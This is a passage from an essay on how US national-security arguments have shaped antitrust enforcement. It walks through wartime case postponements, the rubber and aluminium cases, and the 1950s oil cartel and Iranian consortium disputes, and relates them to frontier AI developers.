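# National security arguments against breakups and antitrust action: the historical record and its use for frontier AI

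## How a national security argument enters an antitrust case

American antitrust law protects competition between companies. The government uses it to sue monopolies, block mergers and occasionally break up firms. Companies facing such action have often argued that it would endanger national security, and the armed services or the Defense Department have often supported them. The argument was common during the Second World War, when the government was suing firms that also supplied its weapons, and it returned in disputes over oil, telephones, computers, munitions and mobile-phone chips. Frontier AI developers (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) now make similar arguments.

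Whether a national security argument changed the outcome of an antitrust case doesn't show whether its prediction came true.

The United States has the best-documented record of national security arguments in antitrust cases, partly because of how its policy treats them. In 2016 it told the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that merger review serves the public best by looking only at competition. *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI* (O'Keefe, 2020), a survey of past cases written while O'Keefe worked on policy at OpenAI, quotes the statement. Several other countries let a minister clear or stop a merger on wider public-interest grounds. In the United States the security argument has to come from outside the ordinary analysis, so it tends to leave a written record, such as a letter from a cabinet secretary, a court filing or a presidential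 order. Most leading AI developers are also American, so American enforcers are the most likely to hear the argument next.

### The statutes and the remedies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover every contract, so courts treat it as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing between rivals, as illegal "per se", without further inquiry. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes as weighing pro-competitive benefits against anti-competitive harms. Section 2 forbids monopolization. The government must show that a firm holds monopoly power and got or kept it through anticompetitive conduct rather than a better product, business skill or luck. Size alone is not illegal under Section 2, and neither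 is charging a monopoly price.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, so the government can act before any harm occurs. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share enforcement of these laws. States and private parties can also sue.

If the government wins, a court has to decide what the firm must do. Structural remedies change what the firm owns. They include breakups, blocked mergers and divestitures, which are forced sales or spin-offs of part of the business. Conduct remedies change how the firm behaves, for instance by making it license its patents, share data or stop favouring its own products. A court can relax a conduct remedy later, but it would struggle to reunite a divided company. Many cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters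 as an order. When the Justice Department settles a case this way, a federal judge must first decide whether the deal is in the public interest, a step known as Tunney Act review.

### Four kinds of claim

Companies and their allies in government have made broadly four kinds of security claim.

- Disruption claim: the lawsuit or remedy would distract a firm from urgent defence work. A wartime maker of gun sights might ask the government to put off a trial because its engineers would spend months with lawyers.
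- Integration claim: splitting a firm would destroy a capability that exists only because its parts are joined. Defenders of the telephone company AT&T argued that the armed forces could depend on the national network because one company planned and ran it.
- Scale claim: only a very large domestic firm can match a foreign rival. In 2019 Facebook warned that Chinese companies would dominate if the government broke it up.
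- Coordination claim: security depends on cooperation between competitors, so the law must shield them from antitrust suits. Frontier AI developers might want to agree on a joint pause in developing certain models, which Lawfare treats as a hard antitrust case.

Postponing the case fully answers a disruption claim, because the engineers will be free when the war ends. It does not answer an integration claim, which is about engineering and, if true, remains true in peacetime. A scale claim is a forecast about international competition, often many years ahead. A coordination claim differs from the other three because the firms want permission to act together, not just to be left alone.

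### Before a judge sees the case

The simplest way to stop an antitrust case is to persuade the government not to bring it. Enforcers have wide discretion over whom they sue, and no rule bars them from listening to the Pentagon. In 1994 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Defense Department, considered the rare merger that might be essential to security even though it raised concentration and saved no money. The Board expected a security argument for such a merger to fail in court, so, as O'Keefe recounts, it advised the Department to take its concerns to the Justice Department and the FTC, which could consider them when deciding whether to prosecute. The Defense Department formally reviews its suppliers' mergers, but it can only make recommendations to the antitrust agencies, which make the decision.

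The President can go further and order the Justice Department to stop. Laker Airways, a British company, began selling cheap flights between London and New York in 1977 and went into liquidation in 1982. Its liquidators sued British and American competitors, alleging that they had set prices together to ruin it, and the Antitrust Division opened a grand jury investigation. The British government was trying to privatise British Airways, one of the accused. It protested and refused to approve new discount fares that American carriers wanted to offer. In 1984 President Reagan told the Justice Department to halt the investigation, and the Department accepted that a President may adjust antitrust enforcement to suit foreign policy. The liquidators' suit continued because a President can direct only the government's lawyers. Reagan acted mainly for diplomatic reasons, but a President who wanted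 to protect a weapons supplier would use the same power.

### Why the argument fails as a defence on the merits

At trial, the defendant must answer the charge that it harmed competition, and a national security argument is almost no help. The reason is a Supreme Court decision about engineers' fees, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), available on FindLaw.

The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade them to compete on price. An engineer could not give a client any figure that would allow a price comparison until the client had chosen an engineer. The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but argued that price competition would tempt engineers into cheap and hasty design, endangering the public. The trial court rejected this defence without making a finding on whether it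 was true, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the trial court should have examined the claim.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, held that it had no need to. Despite its name, the rule of reason does not allow every reasonable argument. A court asks whether the restraint promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that it is, "subject to exceptions defined by statute". Stevens called the Society's plea "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He also rejected the argument that some products are too dangerous for ordinary competition. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if badly made, and an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute.

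"National security" seems unlikely to fare better than "public safety" under this reasoning, and the Defense Science Board assumed in 1994 that it would not. But Stevens allowed that an individual buyer may reasonably care more about quality than price, so the Army can still pay extra to keep two suppliers in business. A defendant can also restate a security concern as a competitive effect. If a merger would give the Army better shells at a lower price, antitrust agencies can count that as an efficiency, and the Board thought most security claims about mergers were of this kind. *National Security and Competition* (McLaughlin 2024) makes this its main advice to merging companies. It says their lawyers should argue a deal's effects on price, output and quality, because those usually are its effects on security.

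That advice suits munitions, where the Pentagon is the customer and feels those effects directly, much better than it suits claims about scale. The supposed benefit of holding off a Chinese rival goes to the country at large, not to the buyers in any particular market. O'Keefe concludes that arguments about great-power rivalry are irrelevant to current antitrust analysis unless someone can tie them to consumers, including the government.

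### The judge's view of the public interest

Judges do consider security directly, as part of the public interest, when the government asks for a preliminary injunction to hold up a merger until trial. The FTC must raise serious questions about the merger's legality and show that an injunction is in the public interest. When the Justice Department asks, courts weigh its likelihood of winning, the threat of irreparable harm, the harm to the defendant and the public interest. The ruling usually settles the matter because the losing side tends to give up.

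Courts can consider security in that balance, but they have seldom given it much weight. In *FTC v. Imo Industries* (1989), the judge accepted that the merger might serve a strong national defence and mobilisation base but still blocked it. In *Grumman v. LTV* (1981), the court found that the public had a greater interest than usual in stopping the deal, because less competition might affect the price and quality of the Navy's weapons. Judge Louis Oberdorfer gave security the most weight in principle in *FTC v. Alliant Techsystems* (1992), a case about tank ammunition. He wrote that security concerns were "entitled to great weight" and could in some circumstances override competition, but he enjoined the merger, partly because the Army had taken no official position. McLaughlin finds that courts give a department's formal stance far more weight than the testimony of individual officers, which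 is sensible because both sides can usually find an officer who agrees with them.

According to the Defense Science Board, by 1994 no court had allowed an otherwise illegal defence merger on the grounds that national security outweighed the harm to competition. But the two antitrust agencies litigated only four defence mergers between 1979 and 1994, and approved more than 300. Court rulings therefore give little idea of how often security arguments worked, because judges never saw the mergers that the Pentagon wanted and the agencies approved.

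### The design of the remedy

A firm that has lost or settled can raise security again when the parties argue over the remedy. Under *Professional Engineers*, an order must be a reasonable way of eliminating the consequences of the illegal conduct. More than one order may meet that standard, and a security argument can lead to the choice of a conduct remedy, a delay or a carve-out. The lens maker Bausch & Lomb obtained a carve-out in 1940. The government had accused it of dividing markets with the German firm Carl Zeiss, and the consent decree did not affect its rights in patents for military optical instruments. An appeal court may also consider security when deciding whether to suspend an order during the appeal.

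### The exemption under the Defense Production Act

Stevens left Congress free to write exceptions, and it has written one for national defence. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers over industry, such as giving government contracts priority. Section 708, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" under government supervision and gives them a defence if they are later sued under the antitrust laws. No other part of the Act gives antitrust protection.

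The procedure is demanding. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the President, must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. That official ordinarily needs the Attorney General's approval to begin talks with industry. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement, and a verbatim transcript is kept. Before the agreement can take effect, the official must certify in writing that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve its purpose. The agreement lapses after five years unless both officials renew it, and either can end it sooner.

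Even then the protection is narrow. A company that relies on it must prove that it acted within the agreement's terms and that the government actively supervised the arrangement. It loses the defence if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. The exemption can cover coordination between companies, but it does not help a firm resist a breakup.

The nuclear fuel industry now uses section 708 of the Defense Production Act. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), an executive order required the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with domestic nuclear companies so that the country would have enough fuel capacity to keep its reactors running. The Antitrust Division approved the arrangement in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) described the protection as a "limited antitrust defense". Such agreements can cover much more than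 weapons. The Act's definition of national defence includes preparing for, responding to and recovering from national emergencies, and the government used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). A House bill would expand the definition again, with more emphasis on public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

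### Whether a claim prevailed and whether it was borne out

A claim prevailed if it moved the decision in the direction its maker wanted. We can often judge this from letters, filings and orders, though a suit that the government dropped after a Pentagon letter may have had other weaknesses too. A claim was borne out if the harm or benefit it predicted later occurred, but the evidence on this is much poorer.

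Suppose a Defense Secretary warns that a breakup would damage military communications, and the Attorney General drops the case. The company stays whole and no damage follows, but these events don't show whether the warning was right, because the breakup never happened. Historians can test such a warning only when officials overrule it and the breakup goes ahead. The overruled warnings may be a poor sample of the rest, if officials tend to heed the stronger ones and overrule the weaker. The armed services may also have spent money guarding against the harm they predicted, in which case its absence is weaker evidence that they were wrong.

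Much of the evidence about military consequences is classified, and O'Keefe concedes that some security interventions in antitrust cases have probably left no document that a researcher could easily find. The public record therefore likely omits some interventions that succeeded quietly. Trials do not supply the missing evidence either, because under *Professional Engineers* a judge who rules a security claim legally irrelevant has no reason to hear witnesses on whether it is true.

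Some claims can be partly checked even after they succeed. A scale claim implies that the company, if left whole, will compete successfully with a particular foreign rival, and their market shares can be compared ten years later. A disruption claim is usually an argument only for delay, so the government can revive the suit after the emergency and see how much of its case remains.

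## Antitrust cases suspended during the Second World War

In March 1942 the War and Navy Departments gained the power to postpone almost any federal antitrust case until the end of the war. They used it to delay cases brought by Thurman Arnold, the most active antitrust enforcer the country had had until then. Their argument was purely a disruption claim. They asked only for delay, so the years after 1945 show whether the companies gained anything more.

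Arnold, a Yale law professor, took over the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in March 1938. He was an odd choice, since his best-selling book had ridiculed the antitrust laws. *The Antitrust Legacy of Thurman Arnold* (Waller 2004) explains that he objected to companies that used their power to hold back output and keep prices high, not to large companies as such. He thought these practices had prolonged the Depression.

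When the country began to rearm in 1940, many of Thurman Arnold's antitrust targets were becoming its arms suppliers. He was then suing 22 major oil companies to make them give up their pipelines. According to *Thurman's Kampf*, Time's 1940 profile of him, the companies complained to the Defense Commission, which wanted more pipeline capacity, and Arnold suspended the prosecution until the Commission gave its opinion. By Arnold's account, which Waller relays, optical firms accused of forming a cartel with German partners threatened the War Department with delays unless the government dropped its suit. The threat failed, and Bausch & Lomb accepted a consent decree in 1940.

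### The arrangement of March 1942

Competitors who needed to cooperate for the war effort already had a way to do so. In April 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson told the agencies in charge of production and prices that firms could act together at the government's request. Officials had to clear the general plan with the Justice Department and put each request in writing. Firms that complied in good faith would not face prosecution, although the Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that turned out to harm the public. *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*, a 1942 article by Hamilton, head of the Division's National Defense Section, reports that under this procedure aircraft makers licensed patents to one another, and small manufacturers in towns such as Ypsilanti and Toledo pooled their plants to win contracts. The procedure dealt with claims that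 firms needed to coordinate, much as section 708 of the Defense Production Act later would.

It did not help companies already under investigation or indictment. They complained to the War and Navy Departments that Arnold's cases were interfering with the manufacture of munitions, and the departments took the complaint to President Roosevelt. On 20 March 1942 the secretaries of war and the navy, Attorney General Francis Biddle and Arnold sent Roosevelt a joint letter, reprinted in Hamilton, that proposed a procedure.

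Biddle and the relevant secretary would study every pending and future case. If they agreed that a case would not seriously interfere with the war, it would go ahead. If they disagreed, the secretary could state in writing that he thought the case would seriously interfere, and Biddle would have to defer it or appeal to the President. Deferral would not exonerate anyone, and the government would ask Congress to extend the statute of limitations. It would also publish each decision and never delay a prosecution for defrauding the government.

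Roosevelt accepted the same day. In *Statement Approving the Suspension of Anti-Trust Proceedings During the War*, Roosevelt (1942) wrote that if antitrust cases were slowing war production, "the war effort must come first", but he also insisted that "it must be made very clear that the war effort is being impeded". The procedure did not enforce that condition. A secretary's written opinion was enough unless Biddle was willing to take the dispute to the White House, and the secretary did not have to show which contract would be delayed or how many engineers a trial would occupy.

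The departments also heard from interested parties. Philip Reed, the chairman of General Electric, headed a section of the War Production Board while his company was under indictment, as Manly reported in the Chicago Tribune in April 1942. The left-wing journalist I.F. Stone claimed that corporate lawyers and bankers in the two departments were suspending the law for their former clients. Stone was a partisan, but the procedure had no safeguard against the conduct he alleged.

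O'Keefe quotes two figures for the number of cases postponed. In March 1943 Stone counted 21 that the departments had stopped in the arrangement's first year. All but one were criminal, and the government already had its indictments in all but two. At least five involved du Pont and two General Electric. In a 2007 oral history, Bernard Hollander, who joined the Division a few years after the war, recalled "something like twenty-five" postponements over the whole war. He was working from memory, and he also misremembered the joint letter as an executive order. The two figures are compatible if the departments stopped a few more cases after Stone wrote.

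### The railroads and Arnold's departure

The departments soon began stopping investigations before a grand jury could act. Arnold had prepared three indictments over freight rates, which Stone described as the start of the first major attack on monopoly in transportation. According to Stone, the railroads were fixing their own rates and forcing uneconomic rates on goods moved by road, water and air. Joseph Eastman, the director of wartime transport, asked for a halt, and the under secretaries of War and the Navy backed him. They would allow only the prosecution of labour leaders and others accused of using a strike to make a trucking company raise its rates. Arnold and Biddle refused.

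That offer is hard to reconcile with a claim of disruption. A trial over a strike would also have taken time from people who moved freight, so the objection seems to have depended partly on who the defendants were.

Waller adds that Arnold wanted to indict Averell Harriman, the chairman of the Union Pacific railroad, in the same year that Roosevelt made Harriman ambassador to the Soviet Union. Officials quashed the prosecution in the name of national defence, and Arnold's career as a trustbuster ended with it. Roosevelt nominated him to the federal appeals court in Washington on 11 February 1943, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Arnold, Thurman Wesley*. Waller describes the nomination as a face-saving offer and the railroad case as apparently the last straw. By then, Arnold's prosecutions of labour unions had also angered much of the New Deal coalition and failed in the Supreme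 Court, and Congress had cut his budget.

### Arnold's case that monopoly was the bottleneck

Arnold never accepted that antitrust enforcement conflicted with war production. In *The Antitrust Laws in the Present Emergency* (Arnold, 1941), a speech to Californian lawyers three months before Pearl Harbor, he called the Sherman Act the government's main instrument for removing restraints on production and said the defence effort needed it. By this reasoning, suing a cartel that kept a metal scarce would help war production.

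Hamilton wrote that 56 corporations held almost three quarters of defence contracts by value just before the United States entered the war. Their managers feared what new capacity would do to their prices once peace came, he wrote, though he did not consider them unpatriotic. He cited Britain as a warning. According to a 1940 article in The Economist, the British government had recruited its wartime controllers from the established producers, output of tanks and aircraft had fallen badly short, and the government had to bring in outsiders nine months late.

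The Division also had a list of suspect materials, including magnesium, beryllium, nitrogen, machine tools and tungsten carbide, a very hard compound used in cutting tools. One of its lawyers told the Senate in April 1942 that a cartel between General Electric and the German firm Krupp was "directly responsible" for America's disadvantage in tungsten carbide. This was a prosecutor's allegation, and because the case was postponed, no court would test it during the war. There is more evidence on rubber and aluminium.

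### Synthetic rubber

From 1929, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the German chemical company I.G. Farben divided their markets worldwide, with Standard taking oil and I.G. Farben taking chemicals, including artificial rubber. Standard could not return to the rubber business without I.G. Farben's consent.

The exchange of technology was lopsided. Standard's chemists invented butyl, a synthetic rubber, and the company sent the details to I.G. Farben. But the Nazi government refused to let I.G. Farben tell Standard how to make buna, the German company's own synthetic rubber. I.G. Farben did transfer the buna patents to companies it shared with Standard, to keep the American government from seizing them as enemy property, but it withheld the practical knowledge needed to run a plant. When the United States Navy sent an inspector to look into butyl, a Standard official wrote in a report, later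 printed in The New Republic, that he "could not very well steer his interest away from the process", but was confident the inspector had learned little.

Japan's advance into Southeast Asia after Pearl Harbor cut off most of America's natural rubber. Arnold was ready to seek a criminal indictment, and Standard protested that a suit would disrupt its war work. Waller believes that Arnold would probably have gone ahead in peacetime. Instead the War Department's influence pushed him into a settlement, filed on 25 March 1942, five days after the joint letter. Its terms were:

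- The American companies had to cut all ties with I.G. Farben.
- The patents on butyl and buna went to the two jointly created American companies, along with the know-how for using them.
- Until the war ended, those companies had to license the patents free of royalties to anyone who asked.
- Ten defendants paid fines of $5,000 each, $50,000 in all.

The claim of disruption had led to a conduct remedy and a trivial fine instead of the threatened criminal trial. But within days, the settlement also gave Arnold what he said the war needed, whereas a contested trial might have taken years. The economists George Stocking and Myron Watkins, quoted by O'Keefe, wrote in 1946 that the rubber programme, "freed from cartel restrictions", eventually expanded enough to meet emergency needs.

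It is hard to say how much of that was due to the decree. Free licences removed a legal obstacle, but the government financed the new plants, and every manufacturer had a reason to switch once natural rubber was gone. Arnold's account of the years before the war is better supported, because it rests largely on Standard's own papers. Even so, the case never went to trial. Arnold was careful to attribute the company's conduct to greed, while Senator Harry Truman said it approached treason.

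### Aluminium

When war broke out in Europe, the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only US producer of primary aluminium, the newly smelted metal that aircraft makers needed in huge quantities. The government had been suing it for monopolization since 1937. Alcoa was slow to add capacity, and the government built its own smelters. It relied on Alcoa to run most of them, because few others knew how.

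Both sides can therefore cite the case. Arnold was right that a monopolist might hesitate to build plants that would glut its market after the war, and the service departments were right that the monopolist's engineers were hard to replace. Public money solved the shortage, and the lawsuit played little part.

The lawsuit mattered more afterwards. In 1945 a federal appeals court held that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market, but postponed deciding on a remedy until the government had disposed of its own aluminium plants. The government then transferred smelters to two newer producers, Reynolds and Kaiser. Alcoa lost its monopoly but kept all its own plants, so the sale of public property partly achieved what a breakup would have.

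The market still had only three firms. In 1950 the trial court found that competitive conditions did not yet exist and kept the case open for another five years, according to *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency* (Abrams, 1952), written by a senior official of the Antitrust Division. The three firms owned about 85 per cent of the capacity to turn raw aluminium into products, while some 17,000 smaller manufacturers needed a supply of metal. When the Korean War brought another expansion, the Attorney General urged the government to give the remaining 174,000 tons of new capacity to newcomers, even at a higher price. Abrams reported that the mobilization agencies had not taken the Division's advice.

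### What became of the postponed cases

The moratorium was never complete. Biddle sued du Pont, Remington Arms and the British firm Imperial Chemical Industries in January 1944 over an alleged cartel in chemicals, firearms and ammunition, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Antitrust Law* records. That August he sued 47 Western railroads for conspiring to suppress rate cuts, according to *Time*, so part of Arnold's dispute with the railroads resumed within eighteen months. The 1942 procedure also covered new cases, so the service secretaries either did not object to these suits or were overruled.

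Most of the cases the departments had stopped were criminal, and they had to wait until the war ended. Congress had suspended the statute of limitations, so the cases did not expire in the meantime. Hollander remembered "a lot of cases" over cartels and price fixing after 1945, and Waller describes a vigorous campaign against international cartels. In that sense the postponement was temporary, as Roosevelt had promised.

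The delay often lasted far longer than the war. The tungsten carbide case against General Electric did not end until November 1948, and nobody went to prison, according to Preis (1948), a Trotskyist journalist who took this as proof that big companies had nothing to fear. The Supreme Court did not decide another delayed case, against the bearing maker Timken, until 1951. Decrees were delayed as well. In February 1945 Berge (1945), in *U.S. v. Allied Chemical & Dye Corp*, cited the war emergency in postponing part of a 1941 settlement over nitrogen until July 1947. Neither Stone nor Hollander followed the cases on their lists to the end, so the number that lapsed is unknown.

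Delay also did harm that a later trial could not undo. If the tungsten carbide cartel was keeping machine shops short of the material in 1942, a verdict in 1948 came too late to help them. The government accepted the disruption claim again during the Korean War, when the Defense Department sought a delay in the suit to separate Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer, from its parent.

### Did the war require it?

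Rexford Tugwell, an economist in Roosevelt's circle, thought Arnold's antitrust campaign was a brief stir that had to give way so that the government could consolidate industry and manage it centrally. Waller describes this view as the conventional wisdom. The big firms had the plants and the engineers, and in 1942 there was no time to create others. Waller concedes that Arnold's defeat was "perhaps" inevitable, given the scale of the emergency and the outlook of the war planners.

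Arnold answered that the Division had kept the antitrust ideal alive even during the war, and the revival after 1945 gives his claim some support. A conference paper, *The Folklore of Free Enterprise*, credits his five years in office with laying much of the foundation of postwar antitrust. His best evidence on production is rubber, where the government obtained the patents and the output without exempting Standard from the law.

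Tugwell's argument is persuasive about whom the government had to buy from in 1942, but less so about whether those firms also needed relief from prosecution, because the government could buy from a company and sue it at the same time. Biddle eventually did this with General Electric, charging it with running cartels with six foreign firms while the company was still, in the words of Time, "hip-deep in the problems of war production".

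## The oil cartel and United Fruit cases in the early Cold War

In the early 1950s the State Department objected to antitrust cases against the world's largest oil companies and the United Fruit Company, which grew and shipped bananas, because of how the cases would look abroad. This objection had no end date, whereas the War and Navy Departments had asked only for delay in 1942. Officials feared that prosecution would supply the Soviet Union with propaganda and encourage foreign governments to seize American property. In the oil case they also feared that Europe would run short of fuel. The propaganda warning fits none of the four usual kinds of claim, because the accusation itself would cause the harm, whatever a court later ordered.

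### The report on the oil cartel

Seven companies dominated the oil trade outside the United States and the communist countries. Five were American: Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon), Socony (later Mobil), Standard Oil of California (Socal, later Chevron), Texaco and Gulf. Anglo-Iranian (later BP) and Royal Dutch Shell were the other two. *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel*, a Department of Justice report to the National Security Council, says that from 1928 on the companies built up a cartel that divided world markets. They priced Middle Eastern oil as if it had been shipped from the American Gulf Coast, wherever the buyer was.

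The FTC began investigating the oil cartel in December 1949, and its staff finished a report in October 1951. O'Keefe recounts that President Truman's security advisers wanted the report kept secret because they thought it would "greatly assist Soviet propaganda". It leaked, and Truman let a Senate committee publish it in August 1952. According to a marginal note in the State Department's collection of official papers, *The development of United States policy regarding the applicability of antitrust legislation*, FTC commissioner Stephen Spingarn drafted the President's letter to the agency's chairman and took it to the White House himself.

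By then Truman had also overruled the same advisers on prosecution. On 23 June 1952 he ordered a grand jury investigation, the first step towards criminal charges, because he had concluded that the cartel did more harm to American interests than a grand jury could. There were security reasons to prosecute, too. The companies had charged the Navy more for Arabian oil than they charged France or Uruguay, and had charged the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, more than their own affiliates.

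### Two security arguments

In January 1953 the National Security Council received a paper from each side. *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum*, from the Departments of State, Defense, and the Interior, began with the military importance of petroleum, which had made up 60 per cent of the tonnage that the United States shipped overseas during the Second World War. Only the Middle East and Venezuela could meet the import needs of the non-communist world, and American and British companies ran almost all production in both, except in Iran. The departments argued that foreigners would overlook the presumption of innocence, so an indictment would help hostile propagandists almost as much as a conviction. They also argued that a trial might start a movement in Venezuela, where every opposition party wanted eventual nationalisation, that spread to the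 American-owned iron mines there.

The departments' evidence was thin. Five months after the FTC report came out, they could cite two articles by the Soviet telegraph agency and one broadcast by Radio Baku. They said the reaction in the Middle Eastern press had "not been highly significant". They had more evidence from Venezuela, where the government had appointed a commission to investigate the companies' pricing, but they considered reactions there to date less important than what might follow.

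Some of their colleagues had doubts about the evidence. An internal State Department memorandum passed on hostile comments from Lebanon, Syria and Egypt that an employee of the companies' Trans-Arabian pipeline had collected, and warned that this was "hardly a disinterested report". It added that a number of the Middle Eastern reactions were apparently to a different lawsuit, in which the government was trying to recover overcharges on oil it had bought for Europe. The three departments also admitted that foreigners might see dropping the case as hypocrisy.

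The Department of Justice replied that the cartel was itself "a serious threat to our national security". The American members submitted identical bids when the armed forces bought oil abroad, and at least three of them had overcharged the foreign aid programme by about $70 million in three years. By agreeing on how much oil to import, the companies also discouraged drilling in the United States, which had less than a million barrels a day of spare capacity, about 15 per cent of its consumption.

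The evidence on bidding and overcharging was the strongest part of this argument, because the Defense Department and the aid agency had themselves complained. The claim about drilling was weaker. The Justice Department noted that American oil investments earned 27.6 per cent abroad in 1948 and 22.7 per cent at home, and blamed the cartel for drawing money overseas, but cheap Arabian oil would have attracted investment without any cartel.

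The State, Defense and Justice Departments all said they wanted to avoid publicity. State and Defense recommended a civil suit, which might end in a consent decree without a trial. Justice preferred a grand jury because its proceedings are secret. It predicted that a criminal case would take twelve to fifteen months and a civil one four to six years.

### From a criminal case to a civil one

Events in Iran decided whether the grand jury investigation of the oil companies would continue. Iran had nationalised Anglo-Iranian's oilfields in 1951, and Britain had organised a boycott of Iranian oil. The State Department wanted the big companies to form a consortium that would sell the oil and end the dispute. The Justice Department instead proposed lending Iran money if Iran eased its export restrictions. Truman chose the consortium, and he could hardly ask the companies to help American policy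 in Iran while a grand jury was deciding whether to indict them.

On 12 January 1953, eight days before he left office, Truman (1953) told the Attorney General that "the interest of national security might be best served" by a civil case, provided that the companies handed over the documents the grand jury had demanded. They refused and asked the court to quash the investigation, according to *World Oil* (1953), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The judge turned them down, although he had already quashed the subpoena against Anglo-Iranian, which the British government partly owned.

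The Eisenhower administration brought the civil suit over the worldwide oil cartel that April. At the State Department's request, the Attorney General had removed six companies from the list of proposed defendants, including Anglo-Iranian, Shell and Aramco, the American companies' joint venture in Saudi Arabia. The British and Dutch governments had asked for their own companies to be left out. The five remaining defendants were all American.

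The State Department prevailed almost completely on this point. A department memorandum from December 1952 shows that its Latin American bureau had wanted the government to drop the whole case, and that Harold Linder, a senior economic official, doubted that there should even be a civil suit.

### Immunity for the Iranian consortium and in the Suez crisis

The companies had already received one exemption because of Iran. In 1951 the United States needed them to coordinate shipments so that Europe would not run short of oil during the boycott, and Truman reluctantly let them do so under the Defense Production Act. They negotiated a clause under which the plan would not require them to break prior obligations, which left their existing contracts with one another intact. The plan ended in 1952, when Europe no longer needed it.

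The consortium raised a harder legal problem because it would last for decades. The United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in August 1953, and that December Anglo-Iranian invited the American companies to London. Phleger, the State Department's legal adviser, recorded in *AIOC Invites U.S. Firms to London* that the department let Standard Oil of New Jersey accept on the understanding that a government consultant, Herbert Hoover Jr., would be present.

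At the National Security Council meeting on 30 December 1953, Attorney General Herbert Brownell said that the Council's policy on Iran was "contrary to the anti-trust laws", and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that this was substantially correct (National Security Council, 1953). Brownell said the Defense Production Act protected companies while they discussed a plan, but carrying it out would almost certainly break the law. He thought the government would have to ask Congress for an exemption, and he expected Congress to use the issue for political advantage.

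Brownell gave the Council a legal opinion instead. By April 1954 the government was rewriting the consortium's terms to match it. In a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Dulles insisted that each member have "complete and unhampered control" over its oil once it left Iran. The companies could therefore produce oil together but had to sell it separately. The five American defendants received 40 per cent of the consortium between them.

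The companies told the administration that they had enough oil elsewhere and would join only for national security, though some of their statements suggest that they were less reluctant. They demanded and received antitrust immunity, although it was doubtful that the Justice Department could grant it outside the Defense Production Act. The Antitrust Division then withdrew its charges about production and refining, because it could not easily attack in court what the government had just approved. This left only its charges about transport, distribution, marketing and pricing.

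In January 1956 the Acting Attorney General tried to withdraw approval from the voluntary agreement that dated from the Iranian crisis, saying that it harmed competition more than it helped defence. The Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned for emergencies, persuaded him to leave it in place. The government and the companies also agreed secretly that new antitrust safeguards would lapse in an emergency. An emergency came later that year, when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal and Britain, France and Israel invaded. The administration again gave the companies immunity, on questionable legal authority, so that they could reroute oil to Europe.

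Europe got through both crises, although Britain and France rationed petrol in the second. Joint planning of tanker routes probably helped, which gives the coordination claim some support. But antitrust law was only one obstacle in 1956. Eisenhower also held back the companies' emergency plan for weeks to press Britain and France to leave Egypt.

Soon afterwards the administration decided that the country was relying too heavily on foreign oil and asked the companies to limit their imports voluntarily. In 1953 the Justice Department had listed agreements to limit imports among the cartel's offences.

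### The decrees and the end of the suit

The Antitrust Division wanted a settlement that would ban price fixing and market division, end the companies' joint marketing ventures, and make them offer surplus oil to all buyers at the same price. To prove its case, it needed documents from the companies' foreign subsidiaries. The judge asked the State Department, which had opposed the case from the start, what effect an order to produce them would have. He refused the order when the department gave a noncommittal answer that leaned towards the companies, and granted it when the department later raised no objection, in effect giving the department control over the evidence.

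Exxon and Gulf settled in 1960 and Texaco in 1963. The decrees restrained price fixing and market division but left the joint ownership of Middle Eastern production intact. Their one structural result was that Exxon and Mobil divided up Standard-Vacuum, their joint company in Asia and Africa. O'Keefe, following the historian Burton Kaufman, attributes the settlements mainly to national security concerns. Mobil and Socal would not settle, and the Justice Department, unwilling to go to trial, dropped the suit against them in 1968. The civil case had taken fifteen years, while the department had forecast four to six.

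The officials' predictions about nationalisation are hard to test because the government softened the case. Nationalisation came anyway, with Iraq taking over its main oilfields in 1972, Venezuela taking over its industry in 1976, and Saudi Arabia completing its purchase of Aramco by 1980. Leniency might have delayed it, but so might the example of Iran, whose government had fallen after a ruinous boycott. Antitrust enforcement might also have eased one of the exporting countries' grievances. Five of them, including Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, founded OPEC in 1960 after the companies cut the posted prices on which the countries' revenues depended.

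The publication of the FTC report is a better test of the warnings, because Truman overruled his advisers and their warning was specific. A few Soviet broadcasts and articles followed, and the companies had a difficult period in Venezuela, but no country nationalised its oil as a result. For two decades, outsiders could not compare the warnings with the evidence, because the government kept the main papers secret until the Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations published *The International petroleum cartel, the Iranian consortium, and U.S. national security* (1974).

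### United Fruit

United Fruit sold nearly 65 per cent of the bananas eaten in the United States by the mid-1950s and owned large plantations in Guatemala. Between 1952 and 1954 the left-wing government of Jacobo Árbenz took 400,000 acres of the company's land for redistribution. During the same period the Justice Department finished a preliminary investigation of United Fruit and found ample grounds for a monopoly suit.

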